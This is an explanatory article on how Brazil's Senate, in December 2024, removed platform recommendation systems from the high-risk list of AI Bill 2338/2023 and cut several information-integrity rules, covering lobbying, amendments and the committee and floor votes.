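# How Brazil's Senate removed social-media algorithms and information-integrity rules from its AI bill in December 2024

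## The AI bill and its rules on platforms and information up to November 2024

On 10 December 2024 Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338/2023, a general law on artificial intelligence. Senator Eduardo Gomes was the bill's rapporteur, the legislator who writes a committee's version of a bill and recommends which amendments to accept. Days before the vote, he removed the systems that select and recommend content on internet platforms from the list of high-risk AI. He also deleted several rules on "information integrity" that opposition senators said would allow censorship. The news site Brasil de Fato reported that the cuts were part of an agreement between the government and the opposition.

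Gomes belonged to the Liberal Party (PL), the main party opposing President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. According to the law firm Covington, Lula's government treated the AI bill as a priority. The bill started in the Senate, so after the Senate's vote it still had to pass the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, before it could become law. If the deputies changed it, it would go back to the Senate.

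### From the jurists' draft to the November text

The bill grew out of dissatisfaction with an earlier one. In September 2021 the Chamber passed Bill 21/2020, whose ten articles consisted mostly of principles. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023), in a technical note for a coalition of Brazilian digital-rights groups, report that critics said the bill gave people no practical way to exercise their rights, set few duties for companies and provided no real system of enforcement. Rodrigo Pacheco, then President of the Senate, responded by creating a commission of 18 jurists, which began work on 17 February 2022 under Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice. The commission held public hearings and a seminar with foreign specialists, and published its draft on 6 December 2022. Pacheco presented that draft as Bill 2338/2023 in May 2023.

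In August 2023 the Senate set up a temporary committee on artificial intelligence, the CTIA, with Carlos Viana as chair and Gomes as rapporteur. Gomes used Pacheco's bill as his base and added parts of nine other AI bills then before the Senate. This produced a substitute text, a full rewrite that is voted on in place of the original.

Gomes rewrote the bill several times. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official log of the bill's progress, shows a first full report on 7 June 2024 and a new one on 18 June, when senators asked for time to study it. The committee then held three days of hearings at the start of July. On 4 July Gomes read out a supplement with a revised text, but on 9 July the committee postponed its vote. Apart from one more hearing in September, it did not return to the text until late November.

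On 28 November Gomes read the version of the bill that the final dispute was about. According to the transcript of that day's meeting, Senado Federal's *23ª* (2024), he said the committee had existed for 470 days, extended its term five times, and received 149 amendments and more than 2,000 pages of submissions. Viana gave senators until 2 December to propose further changes and scheduled the vote for 3 December.

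Most of Gomes's changes between June and November reduced the bill's demands on companies. He widened the exemptions for research and for private, non-commercial use, dropped the duty to appoint a governance officer, and made the preliminary risk assessment, which the June text had required of every developer, a recommended practice. DataGuidance's *Brazil* (2024), a summary of the November changes, also notes that he removed "large-scale" use from the criteria for high risk. The rules on platforms and information stayed in the bill, although technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry (CNI) wanted them removed.

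### Risk tiers and the duties of high-risk systems

The bill sorts AI systems by how much harm they can do. In his report of 7 June, *Parecer da Comissão Temporária sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, Gomes (2024) described the categories in detail. The highest covered uses that the law would ban outright, including subliminal techniques that push people into harmful behaviour, social scoring by public authorities, autonomous weapons, and live facial recognition in public places. The ban on facial recognition had exceptions for police work.

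The bill ranked high-risk systems below banned uses and would allow them on conditions. The June list had thirteen high-risk entries, including software that decides who gets into a school, gets a job or qualifies for a public benefit, as well as self-driving vehicles, medical diagnosis, border control and the analysis of crime data. All other systems were subject only to general duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and keeping it secure.

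High-risk status carried most of the bill's weight. Under article 18 of the June text, a company with such a system had to:

- document how it built the system and the decisions it took along the way
- keep automatic logs, so that others could check the system's accuracy and look for discriminatory results
- test the system for reliability and safety
- use training data that represented the people affected, and act against discriminatory bias
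- make the system's results explainable, within the limits of trade secrecy
- set up a procedure for reporting incidents and malfunctions.

The company also had to carry out a written algorithmic impact assessment covering the known and foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, how likely and serious they were, roughly how many people they could affect, and what the company was doing to reduce them. Developers had to share the assessment with the regulator, which could decide when outside experts must conduct or audit it. People affected by a high-risk system's decision, recommendation or prediction had the right to have it explained, to contest it, and to have a human review it. Covington put the maximum fine for breaking the law at 50 million reais or 2 percent of gross revenue per infraction.

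A social network on the list could still have used software to rank posts. It would have had to assess how the ranking affected people's rights, keep records of the ranking, and explain its recommendations to users who asked.

Article 15 also let regulators add new high-risk uses to the list without going back to Congress. It gave this power to the SIA, a planned national system made up of existing sector regulators and a coordinating authority. By November Gomes had settled on the data protection agency, the ANPD, as the coordinator. The SIA had to weigh the likelihood and severity of the harm and rely on at least one of a set of criteria, twelve in the June text. These included harm that is hard to reverse, effects on vulnerable groups, discriminatory bias and systems too opaque to supervise. Before adding a use, the SIA had to allow public participation and study the impact of the new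 rule.

This power had been disputed from the start. In December 2023 Viana proposed striking the equivalent article from Pacheco's bill, which let a regulator update the lists of both high-risk and banned systems. Gomes rejected the amendment in June 2024, arguing that new uses of AI appear faster than Congress can legislate.

### The provisions in dispute

Article 14, item XIII, put platforms on the high-risk list. In the June text, the item covered the "production, curation, diffusion, recommendation and distribution" of content by "application providers", the Brazilian legal term for companies that offer services over the internet, such as social networks and video sites. It applied only to large-scale, significantly automated activity that aimed to maximise the time people spend on a service and their engagement with it. It would clearly have covered a feed that software arranges to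 keep users scrolling, but not a newspaper's website where an editor chooses the front page.

Gomes, a PL senator, gave reasons for the item in the same report, six months before he removed it. He wrote that recommendation systems, which select, rank, spread or suggest content to users, were among the systems that call for greater care, especially on large platforms. He made the familiar argument about filter bubbles, that these systems could skew debates, including political ones, and create closed groups in which the same ideas keep circulating.

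The item was still in the text of 28 November. Data Privacy Brasil, a digital-rights organisation that supported that text, described the item in its 3 December statement, *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), as a rule on algorithms that hold people's time and attention. The statement cites it as item VIII of article 14, probably a mistake for XIII, since item VIII in the June text dealt with medical uses.

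Article 15 raised a different worry because it covered uses that regulators might later classify as high-risk. In the June text, one criterion for adding a use was a risk to "information integrity", the democratic process and pluralism, such as the spread of disinformation or of speech that promotes hatred or violence. By November, Gomes had added freedom of expression to the things a system might put at risk. He told the committee on 28 November that one could not speak of information integrity without taking account of "freedom of expression with responsibility".

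The addition partly addressed the critics' concerns, but a federal regulator could still bring a system under the high-risk duties because of its effect on public debate, and would have had to judge what counted as a threat to the integrity of information. The charge of censorship was strongest on this point. But articles 14 and 15, as Gomes worded them in June, attached duties to systems rather than to particular statements, and neither ordered anyone to take down a post.

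This criterion was item XI of article 15 in June, but Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), the minutes of the committee's 5 December meeting, cites it as item X. The number most likely changed because Gomes struck out item I, the "large-scale" criterion, in November, which would have moved each later item up by one.

Article 31, which was in the text by 28 November, dealt with generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, audio or video. It followed the article on the duties of developers of general-purpose and generative systems. According to Gomes's description in the minutes, Article 31 linked generative AI to information integrity, freedom of expression and access to information. Gomes had already warned in June that synthetic images and videos could deceive much of the population and even affect elections, and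 had announced binding rules on false news in AI systems.

The remaining two provisions are in Article 2, which lists the foundations of the law, the values meant to guide how regulators and courts read the rest of it. Pacheco's 2023 bill had ten foundations, which Azevedo and colleagues reproduce in full, and none mentioned information integrity. By June 2024 Gomes had added it as item XV, to be achieved by protecting and promoting the "reliability, precision and consistency" of information. Item XVI added the fight against disinformation and hateful speech. Gomes traced this part of the text to two amendments that senators had made to an older AI bill, both of which sought to ban AI systems for spreading false news.

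In the June text, Article 4 defined information integrity as a quality of information that is, taken as a whole, "predominantly accurate, consistent and reliable". Later versions have a broader definition, which describes an information environment that is reliable, diverse and accurate and that supports freedom of expression. The definition is item XXII in the later versions but item XXXII in the June text, where the numbering jumped from XXI to XXXII.

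The change brought the bill closer to international usage of the term "information integrity". *PL 2338/2023 Desafios para a integridade da informação*, a set of slides by Brant, the federal government's secretary for digital policy, attributes the concept to the United Nations, the G20 and the OECD. In the slides, the term means an information ecosystem in which everyone can find reliable and accurate information, and so take part in public life and make informed decisions, and strengthening it includes protecting free expression. The June definition did not mention expression, and was easier to read as a test of whether what people say is true.

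### Why platform rules were already contentious

Senators had been arguing about platforms and censorship well before they took up AI. Bill 2630/2020, known as the Fake News Bill, would have set duties for social networks and messaging services, but it had been stalled in the Chamber since 2023. The version under discussion in April of that year dealt with platforms' liability and their duty of care towards users, according to a technical note by IDP (2023), a law school in Brasília, written with the attack of 8 January 2023 on Brazil's democratic institutions in mind. To opponents of that bill, a high-risk label for recommendation systems could look like a way to bring back through the AI law what they had stopped in the Chamber.

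In the week the CTIA was due to vote, the Supreme Court was hearing a case on article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law. Under that article, a platform was generally liable for what its users posted only if it disobeyed a court order to remove the material. The judges had to decide whether the Constitution allowed platforms this much protection. FGV Direito Rio, a law school in Rio de Janeiro, argued in a court filing that the situation had changed substantially in the decade since the law, citing the mass use of AI, particularly recommendation algorithms, and market concentration. The Court had not yet ruled as the committee prepared to decide whether recommendation systems belonged on the AI bill's high-risk list.

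## Who lobbied against the rules, and what the evidence shows

Business groups publicly objected to the platform rule five months before Gomes deleted it. On 1 July 2024, the CTIA held the first of that week's hearings, on how the bill sorted AI systems by risk. The committee's vice-chair, Marcos Pontes, a PL senator and former science minister, presided and said between speakers that the bill was too restrictive. All seven witnesses criticised the text, and five of them spoke for business associations, according to the transcript, Senado Federal's *17ª* (2024).

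### What the associations said in July

Felipe França, executive director of Conselho Digital, was the only speaker that day to attack the rule on feeds directly. He read out item XIII of article 14 and told senators that it targeted social-media feeds. He said feeds had long since stopped being chronological, so someone who likes football and travel sees posts about them and perhaps none about cooking. High-risk status would bring that sorting under the SIA and the data protection agency. França argued that this regulated a technology rather than a risk, and that it could affect freedom of expression. He could only guess at the harm Gomes had in mind, perhaps disinformation or hate speech. He also recalled that Gomes had repeatedly said he did not want to deal with disinformation, which the Chamber was already discussing in the Fake News Bill.

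França described Conselho Digital as a non-profit that represents the world of internet applications. Large technology companies fund it, according to Agência Pública's *The block party* (2025), an article on tech lobbying in Brazil's Congress. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, lists Google and Meta as members of Conselho Digital. No platform testified in its own name that day, so França's testimony is the clearest record of what the largest platforms disliked in the bill. He did not ask senators to delete the item.

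The other associations had wider complaints and did not mention feeds. Marcelo Almeida of ABES, the software companies' association, wanted senators to start again from Bill 21/2020 and an alternative text by Pontes, and to leave risk classification to later regulation. He called the preliminary risk assessment a form of censorship. Jefferson de Oliveira Gomes, speaking for the CNI, presented a comparison of 37 countries and said Brazil was by far the most restrictive. At a hearing on 2 July, Jean Paul Neumann of Assespro, a federation of IT companies, warned that complying with the bill could cost a company more than the AI project itself (transcript in Senado Federal, *18ª*, 2024).

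The rule's defenders also spoke on 2 July. Artur Romeu, Latin America director of Reporters Without Borders (RSF), said that search engines and social networks bring online news sites about two-thirds of their audience worldwide, and that recommendation systems often put advertising revenue and engagement ahead of quality. He praised both item XIII and the information-integrity criterion in article 15, and called the argument that the bill would restrict the flow of information "absolutely fallacious". Paula Guedes, speaking for the digital-rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, supported the June text as a whole but wanted credit scoring put back on the high-risk list and a complete ban on live facial recognition by the police.

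### The dispute over a closed list

For much of 2024, the main fight was over whether regulators could add to the high-risk list. The CNI and technology companies wanted the law to cover only the risks it named, according to Núcleo's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil’s AI Regulation* (2024), an account by a Brazilian news outlet published the day after the Senate vote. Lula's government officially held that regulators should be able to add systems as new uses appeared. The development ministry, MDIC, disagreed, arguing that Brazil needed more legal certainty to attract investment in AI.

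MDIC's press office told Núcleo that the ministry had met with various organisations to discuss the bill. It said the CNI had taken its suggestions to the ministry and directly to the Senate, which did not accept all of them.

At the July hearings, Mateus Costa-Ribeiro, founder of the AI start-up Talisman, objected that article 15 would let the SIA put almost any model on the list simply because it reached many people, and that only large companies could afford the resulting duties. Gomes removed the reach criterion in November. Ana Bialer, a consultant to the business group Movimento Brasil Competitivo, contrasted Brazil's open list with the European Union's, which she described as exhaustive. But she accepted the bill's basic structure and mainly wanted exceptions like the European ones, such as those for AI that only does preparatory work or improves something a person has already done.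 Guedes replied the next day that the power to update the list would keep the law from going out of date.

Jonas Valente and Helena Martins, two researchers who campaign for communication rights, wrote in an opinion article for Brasil de Fato that the closed list was gaining ground in the negotiations by late November. They said that the economic ministries had joined the talks and that the government, until then a discreet supporter of the bill, had begun to press for a weaker text. Gomes still kept the list open in the version he read on 28 November, and again on 5 December after senators had proposed further changes. His reasons were partly economic. He argued that a closed list would give companies whose risky uses the law had not foreseen an unfair advantage over competitors that it did cover, according to the transcript in Senado Federal's *24ª* (2024).

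Closing the list would not have been enough for the platforms, because item XIII already named their systems. But if that item were removed and the list stayed open, the SIA could put recommendation systems back on it, most obviously under the information-integrity criterion. To be reasonably safe from high-risk status, the platforms therefore needed both item XIII and that criterion removed.

### From the list to "censorship"

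Núcleo reported that the private sector shifted its attention from the high-risk list to information integrity. Opposition senators feared the principle could lead to censorship through content moderation and recommendation algorithms, and lobbying by large technology companies amplified that fear. As a result, the bill often paired "information integrity" with "freedom of expression". Rafael Zanatta, a director of Data Privacy Brasil, told the outlet that talks with companies dragged on because the government insisted on keeping the concept in at least some parts of the bill. He conceded that the concept was new and that specialists did not agree on its meaning. Bia Barbosa of RSF said that information integrity concerned the reliability of AI systems and was not a tool to make platforms moderate individual posts.

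The argument was older than this sequence suggests. At the 1 July hearing, Pontes said that information integrity strayed into fake news, which should have its own law. The next day, Gomes told the committee that a law on AI could not be mixed up with elections or freedom of expression, although his own text still contained the provisions critics objected to.

Marcos Rogério, the PL senator who led the opposition, proposed making this position a legal rule. *Emenda Nº (ao PL 2338/2023)* (Rogério, 2024), which became Amendment 157, stated that only a specific law could regulate the circulation of online content where freedom of expression was at stake, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend it. Rogério based this on article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires any restriction on expression to be set out in law, pursue a legitimate aim, and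 be necessary and proportionate. He argued that a regulator's rule could not meet the first condition. His amendment would still have allowed Congress to regulate feeds through a separate bill.

### Lobbying through intermediaries

The companies had fought the Fake News Bill openly. Google linked to its criticism of the bill from its homepage the day before the planned vote in May 2023, and SOMO recounts that Telegram sent its users a mass notification against it soon afterwards. Both tactics drew public attention, and Google's led to official investigations, which the authorities later shelved. Núcleo found that the sector instead lobbied on the AI bill through associations, law firms and established lobbying groups. An extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Investigative report exposes Big Tech's invisible hand* describes this as the companies' usual method when they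 want to keep their own lobbyists out of sight, and adds that "none of this is illegal".

This makes it hard to say what each company asked for. The rule would have affected YouTube, Meta, TikTok and X most directly, but the best available record of their objections is França's testimony. Accounts of tech lobbying in Brazil often mention two other trade bodies: Brasscom, whose members include IBM and Microsoft, and Câmara-e.net, which represents firms such as Meta. Agência Pública and SOMO describe their work against earlier bills, on data protection and fake news respectively, but neither links them to the AI bill's rule on feeds.

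The companies had the staff for a campaign. For the article in Agência Pública, Núcleo searched LinkedIn and identified 75 people working in government relations for 15 technology companies in Brazil. Meta had at least 19, Google 13 including YouTube, and TikTok seven. Two-thirds had previously worked in government, and the companies had hired about half of them between 2021 and 2023. The count is probably too low because it leaves out the staff of associations and anyone without a LinkedIn profile. It also does not show how many of these people worked on Bill 2338.

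Several observers reported pressure against the rule on feeds at the time. On 3 December Data Privacy Brasil warned that traditional industry and the large platforms were trying to weaken the bill, and listed deletion of the rule among their aims. A week later Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais*, a news report on the day of the floor vote, described "intense" lobbying by large technology companies and called the rule their main concern. RSF said that pressure from technology companies and far-right parties had caused the deletion. Data Privacy Brasil and RSF were both campaigning for the rule, but the news report supports their account of the lobbying. It does not support RSF's claim that the pressure caused the deletion.

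### Who wrote the amendments

There is good evidence that the industry lobbied against the rule, but much weaker evidence that companies wrote the amendments that removed it. The claim that they did comes from Núcleo, whose sources either worked in the Senate or followed the committee. They said it was "common knowledge" that technology companies were drafting amendments for senators. Núcleo did not name a company or identify an amendment drafted this way, and it acknowledged that the practice is hard to trace through public information. Zanatta later told Agência Pública that outsiders in Brazil do write texts for legislators' aides to present, but he was speaking generally.

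The committee received 198 amendments, 47 of them filed on 2 December, the last day Viana had allowed. At least five concerned the rule on feeds. In his report of 5 December, Gomes treated three of them as proposals to take the AI systems of internet applications off the high-risk list: Amendment 153 by Rogério, 165 by Mecias de Jesus and 183 by Izalci Lucas. Amendments 177 and 179 would instead have kept or altered the rule. Gomes linked only Amendment 153 to the removal of the information-integrity criterion from article 15, so it appears to have gone further than 165 and 183. The official log and Gomes's report show that the three deletion amendments had a common purpose, but neither reproduces their wording, so the two documents don't establish that the amendments came from a common draft.

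Even identically worded amendments would be weak evidence of a shared source, because an amendment that strikes out one item may need only a single sentence, and three offices working separately could easily write nearly the same one. Matching passages in the longer justifications that senators attach would point to a shared source, but it could as easily be a party's staff or another senator as a company.

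The late amendments overlap in ways that suggest coordination. Mecias de Jesus filed 19 on 2 December, Efraim Filho eight and Izalci Lucas seven. All three senators proposed changes to the rules on algorithmic impact assessment and on when a company that alters a system takes on a different legal role. Lobbyists making the same requests to several offices would produce this pattern, but so would allied senators working from an agreed list. Government supporters' amendments overlapped too. Humberto Costa and Rogério Carvalho, both from Lula's Workers' Party, each filed one on protecting workers and another on how platforms distribute content.

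There is stronger evidence of lobbying on a different bill, to protect children online, which the Chamber was considering in 2025. According to SOMO, the news outlet Intercept Brasil examined the metadata of two amendments from a deputy who supported former president Jair Bolsonaro and found that a Meta lobbyist had written both. Neither SOMO nor Núcleo reports similar evidence for the amendments to the AI bill.

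Rogério's own role is also disputed. In Núcleo's *In Brazil, Proposed AI Regulation Might Compromise Fight Against Child Abuse Material* (5 December 2024), sources described him as a spokesperson for big tech on the committee. They had taken part in the bill's revision or watched it, and asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. They were well placed to know, but "spokesperson" is a judgement about Rogério rather than an account of something he did, and the article includes no reply from him. The article also overstates the earlier draft, saying it classed all AI applications on the internet as high-risk.

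Rogério told Brasil de Fato that he had acted out of concern for freedom of expression. His record is consistent with both that explanation and the sources' description. He had been trying to slow the bill since July, when he asked the committee to postpone its debate and vote. His reasoning in Amendment 157 closely resembles the argument, made by both França and Pontes, that rules on online content belong in a different law. If he already held this view, he would not have needed a company to suggest the amendment, though he might still have welcomed help drafting it.

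### Visitor lists and missing records

Núcleo asked the Senate for the names of non-legislators who attended its sessions from 3 to 5 December, when the committee held its final meetings. The Senate's security department refused, citing an internal directive that treats visitors' names as personal information under Brazil's data protection law. Núcleo pointed out that the country's freedom of information law covers Congress, and that the Chamber answers similar requests.

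The lists could not have settled who wrote the amendments, because the three senators had filed theirs by 2 December, a day before the period began. The lists might have shown which lobbyists were in the building while Gomes was revising his text and the committee was preparing to vote, but not whom those people met or what they asked for.

Other records are missing because Brazil has no law that regulates lobbying. Britto (2026), a legal researcher at the Rio institute ITS, notes that Brazil therefore lacks the kind of data that showed how much large technology companies lobby in the European Union. Journalists at Agência Pública and the Latin American investigative centre CLIP have filled part of the gap by compiling data on 1,850 lobbying meetings by large technology companies in Brazil between 2019 and 2025. SOMO cites this total but does not break it down by bill.

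### The replies, and the requests that failed

The companies defended their lobbying in general terms in replies to the alliance of news organisations led by Agência Pública and CLIP. CLIP published the replies in *Declaraciones enviadas por compañías tecnológicas a esta alianza periodística*. Google said it regularly speaks to policymakers and reports those contacts openly, as local rules require. Brazil has no lobbying law, so this may amount to little disclosure. Meta said it works with officials and trade groups to share information and contribute to debates that may affect it. Amazon replied in similar terms, while Microsoft had nothing to share.

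The Latin American Internet Association, ALAI, told the alliance that it represents the whole sector rather than particular companies and uses formal channels. ITI, a Washington trade group whose vice-president had testified to the CTIA in September 2024, said its work in Brazil aims to advance technology and widen access to it. None of those who replied mentioned Bill 2338 or the claim that companies drafted amendments. CLIP published no statement from TikTok or X.

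Senators had invited the industry's views. On 1 July, Pontes urged the associations to make their proposals publicly, so that they would also reach Gomes publicly, and said Gomes had obviously received plenty of other input. Ana Luiza de Oliveira Gomes (2026), in a master's dissertation at the University of Brasília, analysed 14 of the committee's public hearings, where 89 outside guests spoke. Zanatta, a critic of the tech lobby, also accepts that it is not a crime to argue for a cause before a decision-maker.

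Despite their access, industry groups did not get everything they wanted. Gomes rejected the closed list, a seat for business confederations on the SIA, and proposals to limit the duties on general-purpose AI. The bill also kept its copyright rules, the industry's other main target. On 5 December he still thanked the CNI, the banking federation Febraban and the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp for their support, as well as Coalizão Direitos na Rede, which had campaigned to keep the rules he was deleting.

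These failures make it unlikely that lobbying alone explains the deletion. The CNI and MDIC had good access to the negotiations and pressed for narrower regulation, but did not get the closed list. Opposition senators had their own political reasons for wanting what the platforms wanted on feeds and information integrity, and Gomes belonged to the same party as Rogério and Pontes.

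## The committee agreement and the floor vote, 2 to 10 December 2024

Rogério filed his late amendments on Monday 2 December. They included Amendment 153, against the rule on feeds and the information-integrity criterion, and Amendment 157, which would have left the regulation of online speech to a separate law. Amendments 151 and 152 would have removed the bill's provisions on copyright and its guidelines on protecting workers, according to Gomes's summary in a supplementary report published by Senado Federal.

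The committee was due to vote the next day. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 24ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024), the official agenda, shows that Gomes added a new text at 12:40 on 3 December and that the committee had postponed the meeting by 16:02. Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado adia mais uma vez votação de regulação* states that senators from both the government and the opposition had questioned two points in his report, but doesn't identify them. Viana announced that both sides would have 48 hours to respond. He said he would accept no more amendments or requests for time to study the text, and that the committee would vote on Thursday 5 December with or without a consensus. Pacheco had already put the bill on the Senate floor agenda for that day.

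The agenda also helps to date the deal. It lists the amendments Gomes was recommending on 3 December, including the three that removed platforms from the high-risk list (153, 165 and 183), which he accepted in whole or in part. The list the committee approved two days later adds only Amendment 157. Gomes had therefore conceded the rule on feeds by the afternoon of 3 December, while Data Privacy Brasil was publicly backing the 28 November text, which still contained it. The opposition then used the extra 48 hours to gain a new article on freedom of expression. The lists don't show whether Gomes also reworded other passages in those two days.

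Viana told the Senate on 10 December that when it seemed the bill might bring in rules for social networks, he had suspended a session so that Gomes could remove the points the opponents doubted, "because I agreed with them". He did not give a date, but the postponement of 3 December is the most likely match. The agenda suggests that Gomes had made at least part of the concession by the time the postponement was recorded, so Viana may have combined two steps in his account.

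The committee met at 10:12 on 5 December and finished in 78 minutes. Gomes presented his report, eight senators spoke, and none announced a vote against it, according to the transcript (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024). Viana cited this consensus when he called a symbolic vote, which has no roll call and records only the senators who object, and nobody objected. The committee also approved two requests for urgent treatment, one from Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, and one from Rogério Carvalho of the Workers' Party (PT), so the bill could go straight to the floor. Correio Braziliense (2024) reported that the vote came only after intense negotiations between Gomes and senators from both camps.

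### What Gomes deleted, added and kept

The new text made three deletions and one addition on platforms and information. It also kept three references to information integrity.

| Provision | Outcome | Amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, item XIII: platforms' content systems on the high-risk list | Deleted | 153 accepted in part; 165 and 183 accepted in full |
| Article 15: risk to information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process and pluralism as a criterion for adding high-risk uses | Deleted | 153 accepted in part |
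| Article 31: generative AI and information integrity | Deleted entirely | Gomes gave the same reasons as for the article 15 criterion |
| Article 77: regulation of online content affecting freedom of expression only through a specific law | Added | 157 accepted |
| Article 2, item XV: information integrity as a foundation of the law | Kept | 201 rejected |
| Article 4, item XXII: definition of information integrity | Kept | 201 rejected |
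| Reporting of serious incidents: mention of information integrity | Kept | 154 and 201 rejected |

The official documents are inconsistent on some details. The committee's list put Amendment 183 under both full and partial acceptance and Amendment 165 only under partial acceptance. Gomes corrected this on 10 December, saying he had accepted both in full. He cited the incident-reporting rule as article 42 in committee and article 41 on the floor, most likely because deleting article 31 lowered the later article numbers by one.

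Accounts saying that the Senate struck every rule on information integrity are therefore wrong. Some of the confusion may come from the committee meeting, where Rogério and Randolfe each presented the same text as a success for his own side. Rogério told his colleagues that he had worked hard to keep the concept out of that day's text and that the passage was gone. But the words he read out, on the "reliability, precision and consistency" of information, match the foundation in article 2 as Gomes had worded it in June, and Gomes had kept that foundation. Randolfe, speaking earlier, had praised Gomes for including the principle of information integrity, which he saw as a way to fight deepfakes.

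Gomes kept the regulators' power to add to the high-risk list, but he partly accepted Amendment 172, from Mecias de Jesus, and strengthened the SIA's duty to justify any additions. He also added article 78, which requires the SIA to study periodically whether the law needs updating.

### The argument over censorship

Gomes told the committee that the rule on platforms had proved "excessively generic" and that its technical imprecision could have unwanted effects on important sectors, including some linked to fundamental rights such as freedom of expression. He did not name a sector or describe a case.

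This is a weak argument for deleting the rule, because the rule was already limited to large-scale systems and Gomes could have narrowed it further. Amendment 189 would have classified as high-risk the large-scale distribution and amplification of content on services that were open to minors or affected their rights. Gomes rejected it, along with Amendments 177 and 179, which would have kept or altered the rule. He said of Amendment 189 that the bill's list of banned systems already protected children, but that ban concerned AI used to produce or spread sexual abuse material, not the ranking of ordinary posts.

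Rogério objected to the concept of information integrity. He called it relative and asked who would have the power to say what was reliable. He warned against creating a "ministry of truth", and said the federal government had already moved towards one by giving one of its bodies, which he did not name, the power to judge what counted as disinformation.

His question was a serious one for the article 15 criterion, which would have required the SIA to make that kind of judgement. It mattered much less for the rule on feeds, which a regulator could have applied without deciding whether any post was true.

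A Supreme Court case on platforms' liability for posts made the subject more sensitive. Rogério connected the two debates, telling the committee that only elected representatives could legitimately regulate these matters. That same day, Justice Dias Toffoli finished voting to strike down article 19 of the Marco Civil, according to Correio Braziliense. He wanted platforms to be liable for some kinds of post, including notoriously false claims that could damage an election, even if nobody had notified them. No other justice had voted yet, and the case concerned a different law, but his vote gave senators a current example of a public authority proposing legal consequences for false statements online.

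Humberto Costa, a PT senator, replied that the opposition was creating an "artificial" disagreement. He said the bill was about companies that gather information and make an AI product from it, not about fake news or the people who spread it. He argued that someone who asks such a system for an article, and perhaps pays for it, should be able to expect its contents to be true.

Costa's reply works well for article 31, which dealt with generative AI, but it doesn't answer the objections to the rule on feeds, which did concern how content spreads. Costa supported that rule too. He told the Senate on 10 December that he would have liked the bill to classify social networks clearly as high-risk.

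Viana made the broadest denial, saying on the floor that the bill did not contain a single line that put freedom of expression at risk and that people remained free to publish their opinions. But he was defending the text after the deletions, and he said in the same speech that he had agreed with those who wanted the contested points removed. His denial is therefore little evidence of whether the deleted rules would have allowed censorship. He also asked why the law should not oblige AI developers to make their systems remove content that encourages teenagers to kill themselves. Many people would support such a duty, but it is a rule about content, which shows how hard it was to separate AI regulation from content regulation.

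Even after the deletions, Eduardo Girão of the Novo party found the high-risk category too vague. He feared that it would let the government intervene directly in online content, which he called disguised censorship. After the vote, Alessandro Vieira, who had written the Fake News Bill, replied that the talk of fear and censorship had nothing to do with the text the Senate had approved.

### The floor vote on 10 December

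Randolfe had hoped for a floor vote on 5 December, right after the committee vote. He had also said that government supporters would use separate votes to challenge Amendments 153 and 157 on the floor. A separate vote, or *destaque*, lets senators decide on one amendment or passage apart from the rest of a bill. It was the most direct way to test whether a majority wanted to restore the rule on feeds.

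The Senate instead postponed the vote on the bill to the following week, as Congresso em Foco's *Senado deixa votação de projeto que regulamenta inteligência artificial para próxima semana* reported. Pacheco later said that he had allowed the extra time because several senators, including Girão, had asked for it. According to the floor transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), Gomes said when he opened his report on 10 December that, in return for the delay, "we would withdraw all our" requests for separate votes. He added that this would do no harm, because the Chamber could improve the bill and the Senate would then discuss it again.

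Girão asked for still more time, with a special debate on the following Monday and a vote on the Tuesday. He read out a list of eleven organisations to invite, all representing business, including Conselho Digital, the CNI, ABES, Brasscom and Câmara-e.net. Pacheco refused, pointing to the 12 public hearings held by the jurists, the 14 held by the committee, and the full Senate's debate on AI on 11 June. Gomes said that each organisation on Girão's list had been heard at least five times.

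Senators had filed 45 floor amendments, numbered 200 to 244. Esperidião Amin, of the Progressistas party, had submitted the first 16 on 5 December, according to Senado Federal, and later withdrew all but two of them. Gomes recommended rejecting everything that remained. Three of those amendments would have reopened the agreement on platforms and information:

- Amendment 217 would have put the systems of internet applications back on the high-risk list. Gomes repeated that the rule was too generic.
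- Amendment 218 would have restored the article 15 criterion and article 31.
- Amendment 201, one of the two that Amin had kept, would have removed the remaining mentions of information integrity, on the ground that the subject did not belong in an AI law.

Gomes rejected proposals from both directions and kept the committee's compromise as it was. The Senate never voted on the three proposals individually because they lapsed automatically when it approved the substitute text, so nobody knows how many senators would have supported Amendment 217.

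Carlos Portinho of the PL had requested a separate vote on Amendment 229. He asked Gomes to confirm that every party was withdrawing its requests, and then withdrew his own. Two other requests were still pending. One was Amin's, on Amendment 239, which would have added criteria for classifying systems as high-risk and limited the coordinating authority's powers. Amin had compared the SIA to George Orwell's Big Brother and argued that under the Constitution only the president could propose creating such a body. Gomes changed the text so that it authorised the executive to set up the SIA, and Amin withdrew his request.

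The PT's request concerned Amendment 243, on AI systems that pose risks to minors. Carvalho had filed the amendment with support from across the Senate, including from Damares Alves, a conservative senator from the Republicanos party. Gomes argued that the bill's rules on banned and high-risk systems already covered the subject. Carvalho agreed at once when the presiding senator asked whether he would withdraw the request.

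Damares then said they had come under "a lot of pressure" that day because of the amendment. She did not say who had applied it, so her remark is not evidence of lobbying by technology companies. She insisted the amendment was meant to protect children, not to restrict anyone's freedom. She said she had accepted its rejection because Bill 2628, a separate proposal on children's online safety, had already gone to the Chamber.

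With no separate votes left, the Senate approved the substitute text by symbolic vote. The presiding senator, Weverton, recorded three objections, from Cleitinho, Girão and Hamilton Mourão. Magno Malta of the PL asked shortly afterwards to be recorded as a fourth, saying he feared what the SIA might become. No senator proposed amendments in the second round of debate that the Senate's rules require for a substitute text, so the bill went to the Chamber without another vote. Several senators who had been waiting to speak did so after the result.

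### Why government senators accepted the result

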